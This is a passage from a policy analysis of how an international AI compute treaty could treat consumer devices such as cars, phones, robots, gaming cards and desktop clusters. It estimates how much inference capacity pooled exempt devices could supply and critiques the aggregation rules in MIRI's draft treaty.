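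NVIDIA also made weaker versions of the RTX 5090 for China. TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D under a 'full sales ban' in China*, which relies on posts in an industry forum, reported that new US restrictions had ended sales of one version. Jon Peddie Research reported in May 2026 that China had then blocked another, which had 24 GB of memory and a firmware lock on its AI speed. The firm expected Chinese gamers to buy the RTX 5080 instead. If these reports are right, the massive investment scenario is now even less likely for the best cards, but the next card down remains available and uncontrolled.

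### Vehicles and phones

Cars seem safe to exempt, except that the maker can install other software on every car it has sold by sending an update. People buy cars to travel, a car costs far more than the computer inside it, and the owner usually cannot change the software.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has proposed using the company's cars for inference in this way. On an earnings call in early 2024, quoted by InsideEVs, he described a service "kind of like AWS, but distributed inference" that would run while the cars were not moving. AWS is Amazon's computer rental business. In October 2025 he called the idea "a giant distributed inference fleet", according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says idling Tesla cars could create massive 100-million-vehicle strong computer*. EVXL's *Tesla’s Parked Fleet as Global AI Network* (2025) gives the reasoning. Tesla's next chip, AI5, might have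 more capacity than driving requires, and the average car is parked about 95 percent of the time. A hundred million cars with a kilowatt of inference hardware each would provide 100 gigawatts, and the cars already have the power supply and cooling.

Musk's kilowatt figure was a guess, and Tesla's fleet is far smaller than 100 million cars. Particle.news' *Musk Pitches Tesla Fleet as Distributed AI Network* reported that the plan was still a concept at the end of October 2025, with no timetable or terms for owners.

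Even a much smaller fleet would matter. If a car's chips were as efficient as a server with eight H100s, a kilowatt would provide about 0.8 H100-equivalents, and 130,000 cars would together have as much capacity as Aguirre's cap allows a single system. With NVIDIA's current car computer, reaching the cap would take about 400,000 cars. The cars could not work together on one large model, because their connections are too slow, but each could run its own copy of a model that fits in its memory.

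A drafter could deal with this by exempting the task instead of the vehicle. The exemption would cover a car's computer while it drives the car or serves the people inside, but not while it answers requests from elsewhere. Some uses would fall in between. For example, a maker might test new driving software on parked cars. This serves the maker but also helps make the cars safe, and a treaty could reasonably allow it.

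Compliance would be easier to check for cars than for privately owned computers because one company controls the software of the whole fleet. Inspectors could examine the updates it sends out and the servers that would distribute requests to the cars. Network traffic would reveal little, because a car that generates 13 tokens per second, at about four bytes each, would send only 4.5 megabytes a day. Electricity use is a better sign, since drawing a kilowatt for eight hours takes about as much energy as driving 30 miles. Owners would notice the loss and expect payment, which would leave records. A government that wanted the capacity in an emergency could still order a domestic carmaker to switch it on, and inspectors would probably find out only afterward.

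Phones are as easy to recognize as cars, and their makers also control the operating system. But any company with a popular app can run a model on its users' phones, so there are many more companies to check. The same task-based wording would work if it barred app developers from using a phone for anyone but its owner. Apple and Google could enforce this, at least for apps installed from their app stores.

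### Robots

Plan A limits the number of robots instead of exempting them. The countries in its agreement would confine AI-run industry to special economic zones monitored like data centers, and would let the production of robots and computing power grow no more than fourfold a year. The United States' cap in 2032 would be 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. Companies would want more robots than the cap allows, so a permit for one robot would cost around $200,000.

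This cap is meant mainly to slow the economic upheaval that robots cause and to make it harder for a country to rebuild chip factories quickly if the agreement collapsed, rather than to limit inference on the robots' own computers. Eighty million robots with NVIDIA's current robot module would together have about 21 million H100-equivalents, or 0.4 percent of the American computing cap. A tenfold improvement in the modules would raise that share to about 4 percent.

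The permits would still solve much of the exemption's problem. Inspectors would have a count of the robots and a list of their owners, and nobody would pay $200,000 for a permit to obtain a computer that sells separately for $3,499. But people could still buy the computer without a robot, because NVIDIA sells the module as a developer kit. An exemption for robots should therefore cover modules installed in finished machines and treat loose modules like any other small computer.

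Negotiators would also have to define "robot". A factory arm, a self-driving truck and a robot vacuum all sense their surroundings and move, but Plan A is probably not meant to require a permit for every vacuum. The definition matters less for an inference limit than for a production cap. If a robot's computer may serve only the robot, a broad definition exempts little computing capacity that could be used for other purposes.

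### Desktop computers and small servers

Defining the exemption by task does not work for personal computers, because people buy them to do whatever they like. Exempting them as a class would require separating ordinary computers from AI machines, and there is no clear boundary between the two.

MIRI's draft leaves the definition of an AI chip largely to a technical body. A staff member who worked on the draft expects the definition to include the personal machines that NVIDIA markets for AI, since many of them are within a factor of three of data-center chips on most measures. They would accept controls on the best consumer graphics cards, but consider a ban on consumer laptops very costly or impossible. That would put the boundary somewhere between a laptop and a gaming desktop. The staff member held these opinions only weakly, and the draft does not commit MIRI to them.

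Denying the exemption to devices marketed for AI could limit slower devices while exempting faster ones. NVIDIA sells the DGX Spark as an AI computer and the RTX 5090 as a gaming card. Under a marketing test, the limits would apply to the Spark but might not apply to the RTX 5090, although the card is much faster. NVIDIA also advertises the card's AI performance, and most phone and laptop makers now do the same. A strict reading of the test would therefore apply the limits to almost every new device, and a loose reading would encourage makers to drop the word "AI" from their packaging.

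The American version, which is based on data centers rather than AI, has the opposite defect. NVIDIA markets the powerful DGX Station for offices, so the controls could cover it only if "designed" is read to include machines whose chips come from NVIDIA's data-center range. The RTX 5090 presents a similar problem because NVIDIA also uses its chip in a workstation card and in a server version of that card. If the test applies to the chip, gamers lose their exemption because the server card uses the same chip. If it applies to the finished card, the workstation version is exempt despite its 96 GB of memory.

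Small servers have no consumer use that could define a class. NVIDIA designed the H100 for data centers, and a server with eight of them is the same machine in a hospital's basement as in a rented data hall. The hospital may have a good reason to keep the server on site, such as keeping patient records in the building. A drafter could exempt servers in hospitals, universities and small firms, but lobbying would lengthen the list, and each exempt place could host someone else's hardware. It would be simpler to give small servers no class exemption and apply only the performance threshold, as MIRI does with its limit of 16 H100-equivalents. The same approach would work for desktop computers. The combined rating of bandwidth and processing performance would put the DGX Spark well below the RTX 5090 and the DGX Station well above both, whatever NVIDIA called them.

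### Who could check each test

The main difference between tests of design, marketing, buyer and place of use is the point at which someone can check them.

| Test | Who could check it | When | Evidence of a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | a laboratory with a retail sample | before sale | fast links between chips, cooling made for server racks, far more memory than the stated use needs |
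| Marketing | anyone who reads the maker's material | before sale | bulk sales to server builders, private presentations to data-center customers |
| Buyer | the seller, using company registers | at first sale | shared owners, addresses or bank accounts; rapid resale |
| Place of use | an inspector or a landlord | after sale | racks of devices, added cooling, heavy power use day and night |

A design test is the hardest for a maker to fake, because the evidence is in the device. But it covers only the device as the maker built it. A laboratory that approves a gaming card with a bulky cooler and 32 GB of memory cannot know whether a workshop will later replace both.

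Marketing is easy to check, but it is almost as easy to change. A company can remove data centers from its brochures while its sales staff keep selling to them. The best evidence of this would be the company's order records, which only a government with the power to demand them could see. Penalties would have to be based on actual sales. For instance, if more than a small share of a card's sales went to data centers, the maker could lose the exemption for that model, which would give it a reason to watch its distributors.

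Tests based on who the buyer is have the longest reach in US law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that the license requirement follows a company's headquarters or ultimate parent, even if the buyer is in another country. Under the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026), exporters of chips such as the H200 to China must also describe how the buyer screens its own customers, and list any remote users in China, Russia and six other places who would rent the chips. Sellers can collect such details for a shipment worth millions of dollars, but a shop cannot investigate everyone who wants a graphics card. A shop could ask for identification from anyone buying more than ten, for example, but a buyer could avoid the check by splitting the purchase among several people or shops. Even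 if the shop's records were accurate, they would cover only the first owner of each card.

Place of use is closest to what an inference limit is meant to control, and it is the only one of the four that covers rebuilt and resold devices. It is also the hardest to check, because inspectors have to find the place first. "Data center" would also be hard to define. Forty RTX 5090s in a garage draw about 23 kilowatts, which a large American house can supply, but few people would call the garage a data center. The text should therefore refer to the number and combined capacity of the devices under one roof instead of the type of building.

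A drafter also has to decide who bears the burden of proof. The US presumption about chip factories is a useful model because the government does not have to show that a particular chip is meant for a data center. A treaty could similarly presume that anyone who acquires more than a set capacity of exempt devices intends to pool them, unless the buyer shows otherwise. A school could do so with a list of classrooms, and a taxi company with its vehicle registrations. The presumption would not affect individual buyers, and it would work even where the devices look ordinary.

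## How much computing power can be pooled from exempt devices

A presumption against large stocks of exempt devices is worth enforcing only if the devices can do a lot of useful computing together. That depends mainly on what data they must exchange. If each device holds a complete model, the owner can give it separate requests, and the devices need not communicate. If the model is too large for one device, several must run it together and exchange data for every token. Devices can also generate text that a central cluster uses to train a better model, in which case they need new copies of the weights from time to time.

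Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, called for a precise estimate of the computing power that people could pool from consumer graphics cards. They did not make one, but measurements of existing systems and some arithmetic give a rough estimate for inference.

### Separate requests to devices that hold the whole model

Ten thousand gaming cards in separate homes can produce about as much text as the same number in one building, because each card can run a model on its own. Gemma 4 31B, compressed to about 20 GB, fits on one card and would take about 27 minutes to download over a home connection of 100 megabits per second (Mbps). After that, a 1,000-token question and an answer of the same length total only about 8 kilobytes. A network delay of a tenth of a second adds little to the nearly 20 seconds the card takes to write the answer.

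The speed of each device and the hours it is available limit how much computing power such a pool can provide. *Scaling Up Throughput-oriented LLM Inference Applications on Heterogeneous Opportunistic GPU Clusters* (2025) describes a way to spread requests over a changing mix of idle graphics cards. The method cut one application's running time by 98.1 percent. It suits work that can wait, because a card may drop out mid-task and another then has to start the task again.

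A pool of exempt devices works well for many separate tasks, such as writing a million different messages or searching thousands of programs for flaws. It cannot speed up one long chain of reasoning, because each token depends on the tokens before it. More devices can still help with a single hard problem if they make many attempts and a program can recognize a correct answer.

### One model split across several devices

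A language model passes each token through a series of layers, which can be divided among devices in two common ways. In pipeline parallelism, each device holds a block of consecutive layers and sends its result to the next device. In tensor parallelism, every device holds a slice of every layer, so the devices all work at the same time but have to exchange data within each layer. *Planetary-Scale Inference* (2025), by Prime Intellect, a start-up that builds tools for decentralized AI, explains that only pipeline parallelism is practical over the public internet.

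The amount of data is modest, about 13 kilobytes per token at each handover for a model with 30 billion weights. Delay is the bigger problem, because every token has to visit every device before the next can begin:

time per token = total calculation time + number of devices × network delay

With two devices and a delay of 100 milliseconds, the network alone takes 0.2 seconds per token. A single conversation therefore gets at most 5 tokens per second, however fast the chips are. Each device also sits idle while the other calculates. Serving many conversations at once recovers some of the lost time, but each conversation needs memory for its record. Prime Intellect concludes that a longer pipeline raises total output only if calculating a token takes longer than the network delay. The calculation often takes less than 20 milliseconds, so over long distances a pool should use as few devices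 as possible for each copy of the model.

Early systems needed many devices to run a large model. *Petals* (2022) describes software that let volunteers run BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, by hosting a few layers each. At 16 bits the model took up 352 GB, so it needed 44 graphics cards with 8 GB of memory and 44 rounds of communication. Storing the weights at 8 bits reduced the number of cards to 22 and halved the delay. This many cards were needed only for their memory, since one card could have done the calculations for a token in less than a second if the model had fitted on it.

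Volunteers also disconnect without warning. A later paper on the same approach, *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023), tested a smaller BLOOM with 7.1 billion weights. When the system kept no record of its work on earlier text, failures did not slow it down, but it had to reprocess all of that text for each new token. It ran at 3.44 steps per second on sequences of 128 tokens and 0.89 on sequences of 1,024. A pool that keeps these records is faster on long texts, but has to rebuild part of the records whenever a device leaves.

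Modern gaming cards need far fewer handovers. In *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) split LLaMA-30B, an older model with about 30 billion weights, across three RTX 5090s. Communication took 17.8 percent of the running time when the cards were in one data center, and 56.6 percent when there was one each in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania.

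Their own software, BloomBee, compresses the data and sends the results for some requests while the card works on others. At 20 Mbps, these two methods together raised output by 76 percent, and BloomBee reached 67 tokens per second across 32 simultaneous requests, or about two per second for each request. At the rental price that Chen and colleagues use, $0.56 per card per hour, a million tokens would cost about $7.

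The same three cards would generate more tokens per second if each ran its own copy of the model. A 30-billion-weight model compressed to 4 bits per weight fits on one RTX 5090, which can probably generate about 54 tokens per second for a single user. Three cards would generate about 160 in total, before any gain from batching. Splitting a model over the internet makes sense only for someone who cannot compress it enough to fit on one card, or who is unwilling to accept the resulting loss of accuracy.

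In *Parallax*, Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3-32B on five RTX 5090s and two RTX 4090s in separate data centers, with an average delay of 10 milliseconds. At 16 bits, the system completed up to 0.40 requests per second. If the answers averaged 500 tokens, that would be 200 tokens per second from seven cards. The software keeps each copy of the model within one region, uses as few cards per copy as it can and reassigns layers when a card joins or leaves. Planning the layout for 256 cards took less than 10 milliseconds, so turnover among volunteers need not be a serious obstacle. But the inference test used only seven machines, all in data centers with better connections than most homes.

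### Clusters of desktop computers

Computers side by side can run much larger models. Geerling (2025), in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, tested four Apple desktop computers on loan from the company. Together they had 1.5 terabytes of memory and cost just under $40,000. They ran Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. The model takes up more than 600 GB, so it does not fit on any one of the machines. The table compares their speeds, reported in AppleInsider's *AI calculations on Mac cluster gets a big boost*, with those of the three gaming cards.

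| Hardware | Model | Connection | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three RTX 5090s, Petals software | LLaMA-30B | 20 Mbps | about 38, over 32 requests |
| Three RTX 5090s, BloomBee software | LLaMA-30B | 20 Mbps | 67, over 32 requests |
| One Mac Studio | DeepSeek V3.1 (671 billion weights) | none | 21.1 |
| Two Mac Studios | DeepSeek V3.1 | direct cable | 27.8 |
| Four Mac Studios | DeepSeek V3.1 | direct cables | 32.5 |
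| Two Mac Studios | Kimi K2 Thinking | direct cable | 21.6 |
| Four Mac Studios | Kimi K2 Thinking | direct cables | 28.3 |

Four machines have about four times the memory bandwidth of one, but they ran DeepSeek V3.1 only 1.5 times as fast. Even that gain required a new feature that lets each computer read another's memory directly, which cuts the delay between them from 300 microseconds to less than 50. Weinbach (2025), in *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster*, reports that Kimi K2 ran at 5 tokens per second over a standard connection and 25 with the new feature. The standard connection was itself a short cable, with a delay hundreds of times shorter than that of a long internet link.

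Such clusters are hard to enlarge. Geerling found no switch for these cables, so every computer had to connect directly to every other. The software supported at most four computers, was unfinished and sometimes crashed. The hardware has since improved. Apple (2026) now sells a Mac Studio with up to 512 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 1.2 terabytes per second, and advertises that four of them run inference up to three times as fast as one.

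A limit based only on operations per second could miss the cluster, a $40,000 installation that can run a trillion-parameter model. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reports that the chip in the machines Geerling tested performs 26 trillion operations per second and has a memory bandwidth of 819 GB per second. Four of these machines together have about a tenth of an H100's processing performance, but nearly the same memory bandwidth and 19 times the memory. MIRI's memory test would cover the cluster if shared memory counts.

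Pooling can also combine machines with different strengths. In a test that Willison describes, a DGX Spark processed the prompt and a Mac Studio generated the answer. The Spark calculates faster, while the Mac reads its memory three times as fast. After processing the prompt, the Spark sent its record of it to the Mac over a 10-gigabit cable. For Llama-2 13B, an older model with large records, Prime Intellect puts the record at 0.82 megabytes per token. A 1,000-token prompt would then take 0.7 seconds to send over the cable, but almost two minutes at the average American upload speed of 57 Mbps. Most newer models have smaller records, but this arrangement will still work much better inside a building than between homes.

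### Devices that produce samples for further training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program grades the attempts, and training makes successful kinds of answers more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, so a developer can send that work to scattered devices and update the weights in one central cluster.

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes two weeks of training QwQ-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, with the help of volunteers' machines around the world. The machines downloaded the current weights and returned answers to mathematics and programming problems. Each round required 4,096 answers, 16 for each of 256 problems. Sending out the 62 GB of weights took an average of 14 minutes at about 590 Mbps. The answers were far smaller. Even if each had 10,000 tokens, all the answers in a round would total about 160 MB.

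The devices did not have to wait for the newest weights, because the training method works with answers from a version two rounds old. Jaghouar and colleagues think it could work with a lag of four or five rounds, which would help people with ordinary connections. At the American average download speed of 310 Mbps, the weights would take 27 minutes to arrive, longer than the roughly 22 minutes the central cluster needed for a round of training.

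Producing the answers took about 4.5 times as much computation as training on them. More than 80 percent of the work was therefore inference, which a treaty might exempt if it ran on small devices. The rest needed a cluster with fast connections, and the method starts from a model that someone has already trained at much greater expense. But a regulator who metered only the central cluster would underestimate the run's computation by a factor of more than five. Jaghouar and colleagues expect inference's share to rise as models attempt harder problems and fail more often.

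The resulting model was only slightly better than its starting model. Its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest rose from 76.6 to 78.8, but its score on a test of following instructions fell from 83.4 to 81.5. Kryś and colleagues cite other researchers' results in which the new model did worse than the starting model, though they say it is unclear whether decentralization was the reason. Although the run is good evidence that the division of labor works, it is weak evidence that the approach is worthwhile.

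The run is also weaker evidence about gaming cards than it first appears. Jaghouar and colleagues write that consumer cards can produce the answers, but the run used 16-bit weights, so one copy of the model would have needed at least three RTX 5090s. A compressed copy would fit on a single card, but the system checks the volunteers' work and can detect compressed models. Someone who owned all the devices would have less need for such checks.

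Two months later, the same company ran a larger pool that only produced answers. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports that 1,253 chips generated four million answers, and that more than 1,250 of them joined within three days. Contributors brought 49 servers with eight H200s each and 43 with eight H100s each, for a total of 736 data-center chips. If the rest were all RTX 4090s, gaming cards supplied about 15 percent of the pool's memory bandwidth. The largest model, DeepSeek-R1, ran on single H200 servers or pairs of smaller servers. The pool consisted mainly of small servers, so it would have been much weaker under an exemption that covered only consumer devices.

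### The size of earlier pools

Volunteers have assembled far more hardware for other purposes. Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on people's computers, had 280,000 graphics cards and 4.8 million ordinary processors at its peak, according to Kryś and colleagues. It was the first pool to exceed 10^18 operations per second, equal on paper to about 1,000 H100s. Kryś and colleagues warn against applying this figure directly to AI, because protein simulations are a very different kind of calculation.

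The number of participants is more informative than the computing power they supplied, because gaming cards have improved greatly since then. Graphics cards supplied about 94 percent of that computing power, averaging about 3.4 trillion operations per second each. If 280,000 people contributed an RTX 5090 today, the pool would match about 59,000 H100s in arithmetic speed and 150,000 in memory bandwidth. However, most volunteers own weaker cards. Many of those who joined in 2020 also wanted to help fight COVID-19, and a secret or unpopular project would attract fewer people.

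Payment attracts more people than charity does. Until September 2022, owners of graphics cards could earn money by "mining" the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which meant guessing answers to a mathematical puzzle. Shortly before mining ended, the network made roughly 900 trillion guesses per second, equivalent to about 15 million gaming cards such as the RTX 3070, each making about 60 million. Each guess required reading about 8 kilobytes from memory, so memory bandwidth was the main limit, as it is when a chip generates text for one user. The whole network must have read about 7 × 10^18 bytes per second, about the same as 2.2 million H100s can read. Some of the machines could do nothing but mine, and many of the cards had only 8 GB of memory, enough for a small language model. But the episode shows that ordinary owners will run their cards day and night if it is profitable.

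A single buyer has also pooled consumer devices. In 2010 the US Air Force Research Laboratory spent about $2 million linking about 1,760 PlayStation 3 game consoles into a computer that performed some 500 trillion operations per second. It was then one of the most powerful computers in the world. One H100 now performs nearly twice as many operations per second, though on lower-precision numbers. The laboratory chose consoles because they were cheap for their performance, and a buyer facing a limit on data-center chips would have another reason to use consumer devices.

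### Rahman's simulated training runs

The most detailed study of scattered hardware under a treaty concerns training. Rahman simulated a developer training a large model across sites with up to 16 H100-equivalents each, the most that MIRI's original draft leaves unregistered. The sites are connected at 100 Mbps with a 100-millisecond delay, and the developer has up to about two years to train the model. Each site trains its own copy for a number of steps, then the sites exchange compressed summaries of their changes and average them.

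| Training computation, after losses from scattering | Sites | Cost of hardware | Computation for an equally good model in one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 2, with 16 H100s each | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 operations | 34, with 16 GH200s each | $30.7 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 operations | 4,706, with 16 H100s each | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The first column already accounts for the efficiency lost as the copies drift apart between exchanges. The last column gives the computation a single cluster would need to train an equally good model. It is lower than the first column in the larger runs because sites with little memory have to train models that are too small for so much computation. The third row costs 124 times as much as the second but improves the result only as much as a 3.3-fold increase in single-cluster computation would. The costs include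 servers and networking equipment but not electricity, buildings or staff. MIRI's later limit on memory would rule out the sites with GH200s and make the 10^25 run more expensive.

Rahman considers it a robust conclusion that scattered sites can exceed the thresholds, but regards the exact figures above 10^26 operations as quite uncertain. The largest published run of this type used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about a two-hundredth of the largest simulated run. Most of the efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies, and the simulation extends them to models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. At around 2,000 sites, a more pessimistic assumption about compression would cut the effective computation by 49 percent. The adjustment for model quality uses a formula fitted to smaller runs and could be too high or too low. The simulation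 also assumes that the developer has enough fresh training data and that no site falls behind.

These results are for pretraining on data-center chips, and their cost curve does not apply to inference. Training becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows because the copies of the model have to be reconciled, but copies answering separate requests don't need to communicate. The 4,706 sites in the last row would therefore have 4,706 times the inference capacity of one site, or about three-quarters of Aguirre's cap. Slow connections also matter less for inference. In the simulation, cutting the connection from 100 Mbps to 10 Mbps raises the cost of a 10^25 training run from $31 million to $2.8 billion, but a gaming card that produces 600 tokens per second sends only about 0.02 Mbps of text.

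The simulation's results also don't apply to training on gaming cards, because it assumes sites with at least 1,280 GB of memory and an RTX 5090 has 32 GB. Training takes about 14 bytes of memory per weight, so one card could train a model with little more than two billion weights.

### A budget for matching 1,000 H100s

Aguirre's scheme would require a cluster with fast connections to obtain regular permission once its capacity reaches 1,000 H100-equivalents, which would fill 125 servers with eight chips each. The following budget estimates how many RTX 5090s would produce the same amount of text with Gemma 4 31B at 4 bits per weight.

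The estimate assumes that there are always more requests than the hardware can serve, that the record of each conversation takes up 1 GB, and that software needs 2 GB on each chip. It also assumes that both kinds of chip come equally close to their theoretical speeds. This last assumption probably favors the gaming cards, because programmers tune their software more carefully for data centers.

- **Server with eight H100s.** It has 640 GB of memory. One copy of the model takes 20 GB and the software 16, which leaves room for 604 conversations. To add a token to each, the server reads 624 GB at 26,800 GB per second, which takes 23 milliseconds. It produces about 25,900 tokens per second, and 125 servers produce 3.24 million.
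- **RTX 5090.** After 20 GB for the model and 2 for the software, it has room for 10 conversations. It reads 30 GB at 1,792 GB per second, which takes 17 milliseconds, and produces about 600 tokens per second.

Matching the servers would therefore take about 5,400 gaming cards, 2.9 times the 1,870 that would be enough if only bandwidth mattered. The extra cards are needed because each one batches fewer conversations together. The server reads its copy of the weights once for 604 conversations, so it reads about 1 GB for each token it produces. The gaming card reads its copy once for only 10 conversations, so it reads 3 GB per token.

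Shorter conversations slightly reduce the number of gaming cards needed to match the data center. If each conversation's record took up a tenth as much memory, both kinds of chip could serve so many conversations at once that arithmetic speed would limit them, and the number would fall to about 4,700. If every chip served only one user, 1,870 cards would be enough, but most of the data center's capacity would go unused.

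| | 125 servers with H100s | 5,400 RTX 5090s |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $31 million | $27 million, plus computers to hold the cards |
| Maximum power | 1.3 MW | 3.1 MW |
| Electricity for a year at 12 cents per kWh | $1.3 million | $3.3 million |

The purchase costs are about the same. The gaming cards would cost about $33 million, including an assumed $1,000 per card for the rest of the computer. The cards alone would cost $51 million at the $9,500 each that some resellers ask. Renting them would cost about $27 million a year at the price that Chen and colleagues use. The electricity figures are upper limits, since a card that spends most of its time reading memory draws less than its maximum power.

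Price would therefore not deter a company that could otherwise afford the servers, and a government would barely notice it. The number of cards is not large either, since the stockpiles in Grunewald's simulations were dozens of times bigger.

Someone who relied on volunteers would not have to buy the cards but would need more of them. If each card were available for eight hours a day, matching the servers around the clock would take about 16,000 cards. Folding@home had 17 times that many graphics cards at its peak. Phones would be a much poorer substitute. Matching the bandwidth of 1,000 H100s would take about 29,000 phones at 115 GB per second each, and each phone could run only models of a few gigabytes.

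### How the budget changes when the model does not fit on one card

Suppose the owner wants to run the same model at 16 bits to preserve its full accuracy. The model then takes up 62 GB, so each copy needs three RTX 5090s, which together have room for 28 conversations after allowing for software. The H100 servers lose little throughput because each still has room for 562 conversations. Together, the 125 servers produce 3.02 million tokens per second.

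The gaming cards' output depends on where they are. If three cards share a computer and exchange data fast enough to work on every layer together, they could produce about 1,670 tokens per second. If they take turns instead, a full pass takes 50 milliseconds and they produce about 560 tokens per second. If they are at separate sites, each card also adds a network delay. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, a pass takes 350 milliseconds and the group produces only 80 tokens per second. Chen and colleagues measured a similar speed, 67 tokens per second, with three cards and a model of similar size, although the main limit in their test was a slow connection rather than distance.

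| Arrangement | Tokens per second per card | Cards needed | Purchase | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit model, one copy on each card | 597 | 5,400 | $27 million | 3.1 MW |
| 16-bit model, three cards in one computer, working together | up to 557 | 5,400 | $27 million | 3.1 MW |
| 16-bit model, three cards in one computer, taking turns | 186 | 16,000 | $81 million | 9.3 MW |
| 16-bit model, three sites, 10-millisecond delay | 116 | 26,000 | $130 million | 15 MW |
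| 16-bit model, three sites, 100-millisecond delay | 27 | 113,000 | $566 million | 65 MW |

Splitting the model between distant sites thus makes the pool about twenty times as expensive. The two rows with separate sites leave out data transfer time, which would make them worse on a slow connection, but software could improve them. Chen and colleagues moved part of the conversation records into the computers' ordinary memory, which let them serve up to 128 requests at once and raised output by 14 percent. Short conversations would help more, because a group of cards that can hold ten times as many could produce almost ten times as much text in the same 350 milliseconds.

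Splitting a model across sites slows it more as the model gets larger. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 500 GB at 4 bits per weight, so it would need about 20 gaming cards. If each card were at a separate site, with a delay of 100 milliseconds between sites, each conversation would receive one token every two seconds. Four Mac Studios can run such a model at 28 tokens per second, but only because short cables connect them. In practice, gaming cards scattered among homes can supply large amounts of text from models that fit on one card, while the largest open-weight models need either a server or a group of exempt devices in the same building.

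## Rules that count pooled devices as one installation

If an exemption applied to each device separately, one owner could buy 5,400 gaming cards and match the output of 1,000 H100s without owning any device that the limit covers. The text therefore needs an aggregation rule, which specifies when to count several devices as one installation and add up their capacities. The rule has to rest on some link between the devices, such as a shared location, a fast connection, a common owner, a common controller or a shared workload.

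### What can link separate devices

A shared location is the easiest link to prove, because an inspector can count the devices in a room. A location test also works for pools that run the largest open-weight models, because their devices need short cables, as the four Mac Studios did, and so have to be in one building. But the test misses gaming cards that each hold a complete model when they are spread across 5,000 homes, where they work as well as in one hall. It can also count strangers' devices as one installation. For example, 48 households in one apartment block, each with an RTX 4090, together have just over 16 H100-equivalents.

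A rule can also count devices in neighboring buildings as one installation if the connection between them is fast enough. Such a rule covers two halls joined by fiber, but an owner can avoid it by choosing a slower line, which barely reduces performance if the devices answer separate requests.

A rule that counts all devices with the same owner as one installation would cover devices in scattered locations, and invoices and company registers can prove ownership. The rule would have to count everything owned under the ultimate parent company, or an owner could divide the devices among subsidiaries. Even then, it would miss rented devices. US export law had this gap for years. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that providing computing power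 over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. Until November 2026, a company that could not buy restricted American chips could generally still rent them abroad.

A controller is anyone who can decide what software a device runs or what requests it answers. A test of common control covers rented servers, car fleets and botnets, which are networks of computers that a criminal has infected. The test is hard to keep narrow because Apple, Google and Microsoft can each change the software on hundreds of millions of devices by sending an update. If the ability to do this counted as control, all three would immediately exceed any threshold. If only actual use of that ability counted, a company could prepare a million devices and remain exempt until it switched them on.

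A shared workload is the criterion closest to what an inference limit is meant to restrict. But an inspector cannot identify a workload by looking at a device. The term is also unclear, because a thousand cards that each answer a different question could be counted as running one workload or a thousand.

### MIRI's three tests

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues counts chips as one networked cluster if they are physically co-located, have more than 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) of total bandwidth between machines, or are "networked to perform workloads together". A cluster that exceeds 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 GB of memory has to be in a declared facility.

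The definition begins with a drafting error. It applies to "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the threshold, and chips can form a set without being linked. Read literally, it counts all the gaming cards in France as one set. Scher and colleagues clearly intend the three tests to have some effect, so a redraft should delete the words "set of AI chips or".

"Physically co-located" also needs a clearer definition. One of the draft's examples of a covered cluster is three servers in the same building, each with eight H100s, so the term covers at least devices that share a building. It could also include two buildings on one site, or exclude two shops that share a wall. Defining it by street address would be crude but would settle most disputes.

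Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gbit/s because ordinary people would not reach it by accident. According to MIRI, this is slower than the connections between AI servers but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data center. Developers considered home connections far too slow for training, so the figure seemed to separate real clusters from scattered machines. Rahman's simulations then showed that training could work at 100 Mbit/s, which is 250 times slower. MIRI responded by adding the memory limit without changing the bandwidth figure.

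No bandwidth threshold would work for inference, because a pool of cards that each run a separate copy of a model can always stay below it. A gaming card produces about 0.02 Mbps of text, so a single 25 Gbit/s line could carry the output of more than a million cards, and a dial-up modem could carry the output of two. The bandwidth test remains useful for models that several machines have to run together.

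The draft's definition of total bandwidth, the sum of the bandwidth between separate machines, causes the opposite problem. If that includes every connection in the network, 251 homes with 100 Mbit/s connections exceed 25 Gbit/s, so any large group of home computers passes the test. The notes to the draft compare the figure with a single internet connection, which suggests that Scher and colleagues did not intend this. The text should refer to the bandwidth between one machine and the rest of the cluster.

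The workload test is meant to cover scattered machines, but MIRI concedes that a prohibition is not always enforceable. Someone could secretly collect thousands of chips in groups below the threshold and, if inspectors found one group, deny any wrongdoing. Fifteen H100s in a warehouse are legal on their own, so an inspector who finds them has to prove that they work with other installations, and the evidence may be encrypted or in another country.

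MIRI was considering training, which leaves a trail of network traffic between the groups. Groups that perform inference can take requests from a common server, or from task lists delivered on a portable drive. Their owner could also argue that each group performs its own workload, so the groups are not performing workloads "together". The wording may therefore not prohibit a pool used for inference, or help anyone prove that the pool exists. A better test would count devices together if they take requests from the same person or return results to that person, directly or through others.

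The draft also bars governments from evading the rules by splitting up, hiding or reassigning chips so that a covered cluster no longer meets the definition. They must prevent exempt stocks from being combined into a covered cluster or rotated among sites to defeat monitoring. These duties bind only governments, so binding chip owners would take a matching national law. The ban on splitting seems to assume that a cluster already exists, so it may not cover someone who buys chips for 300 separate sites from the beginning.

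### Five hard cases

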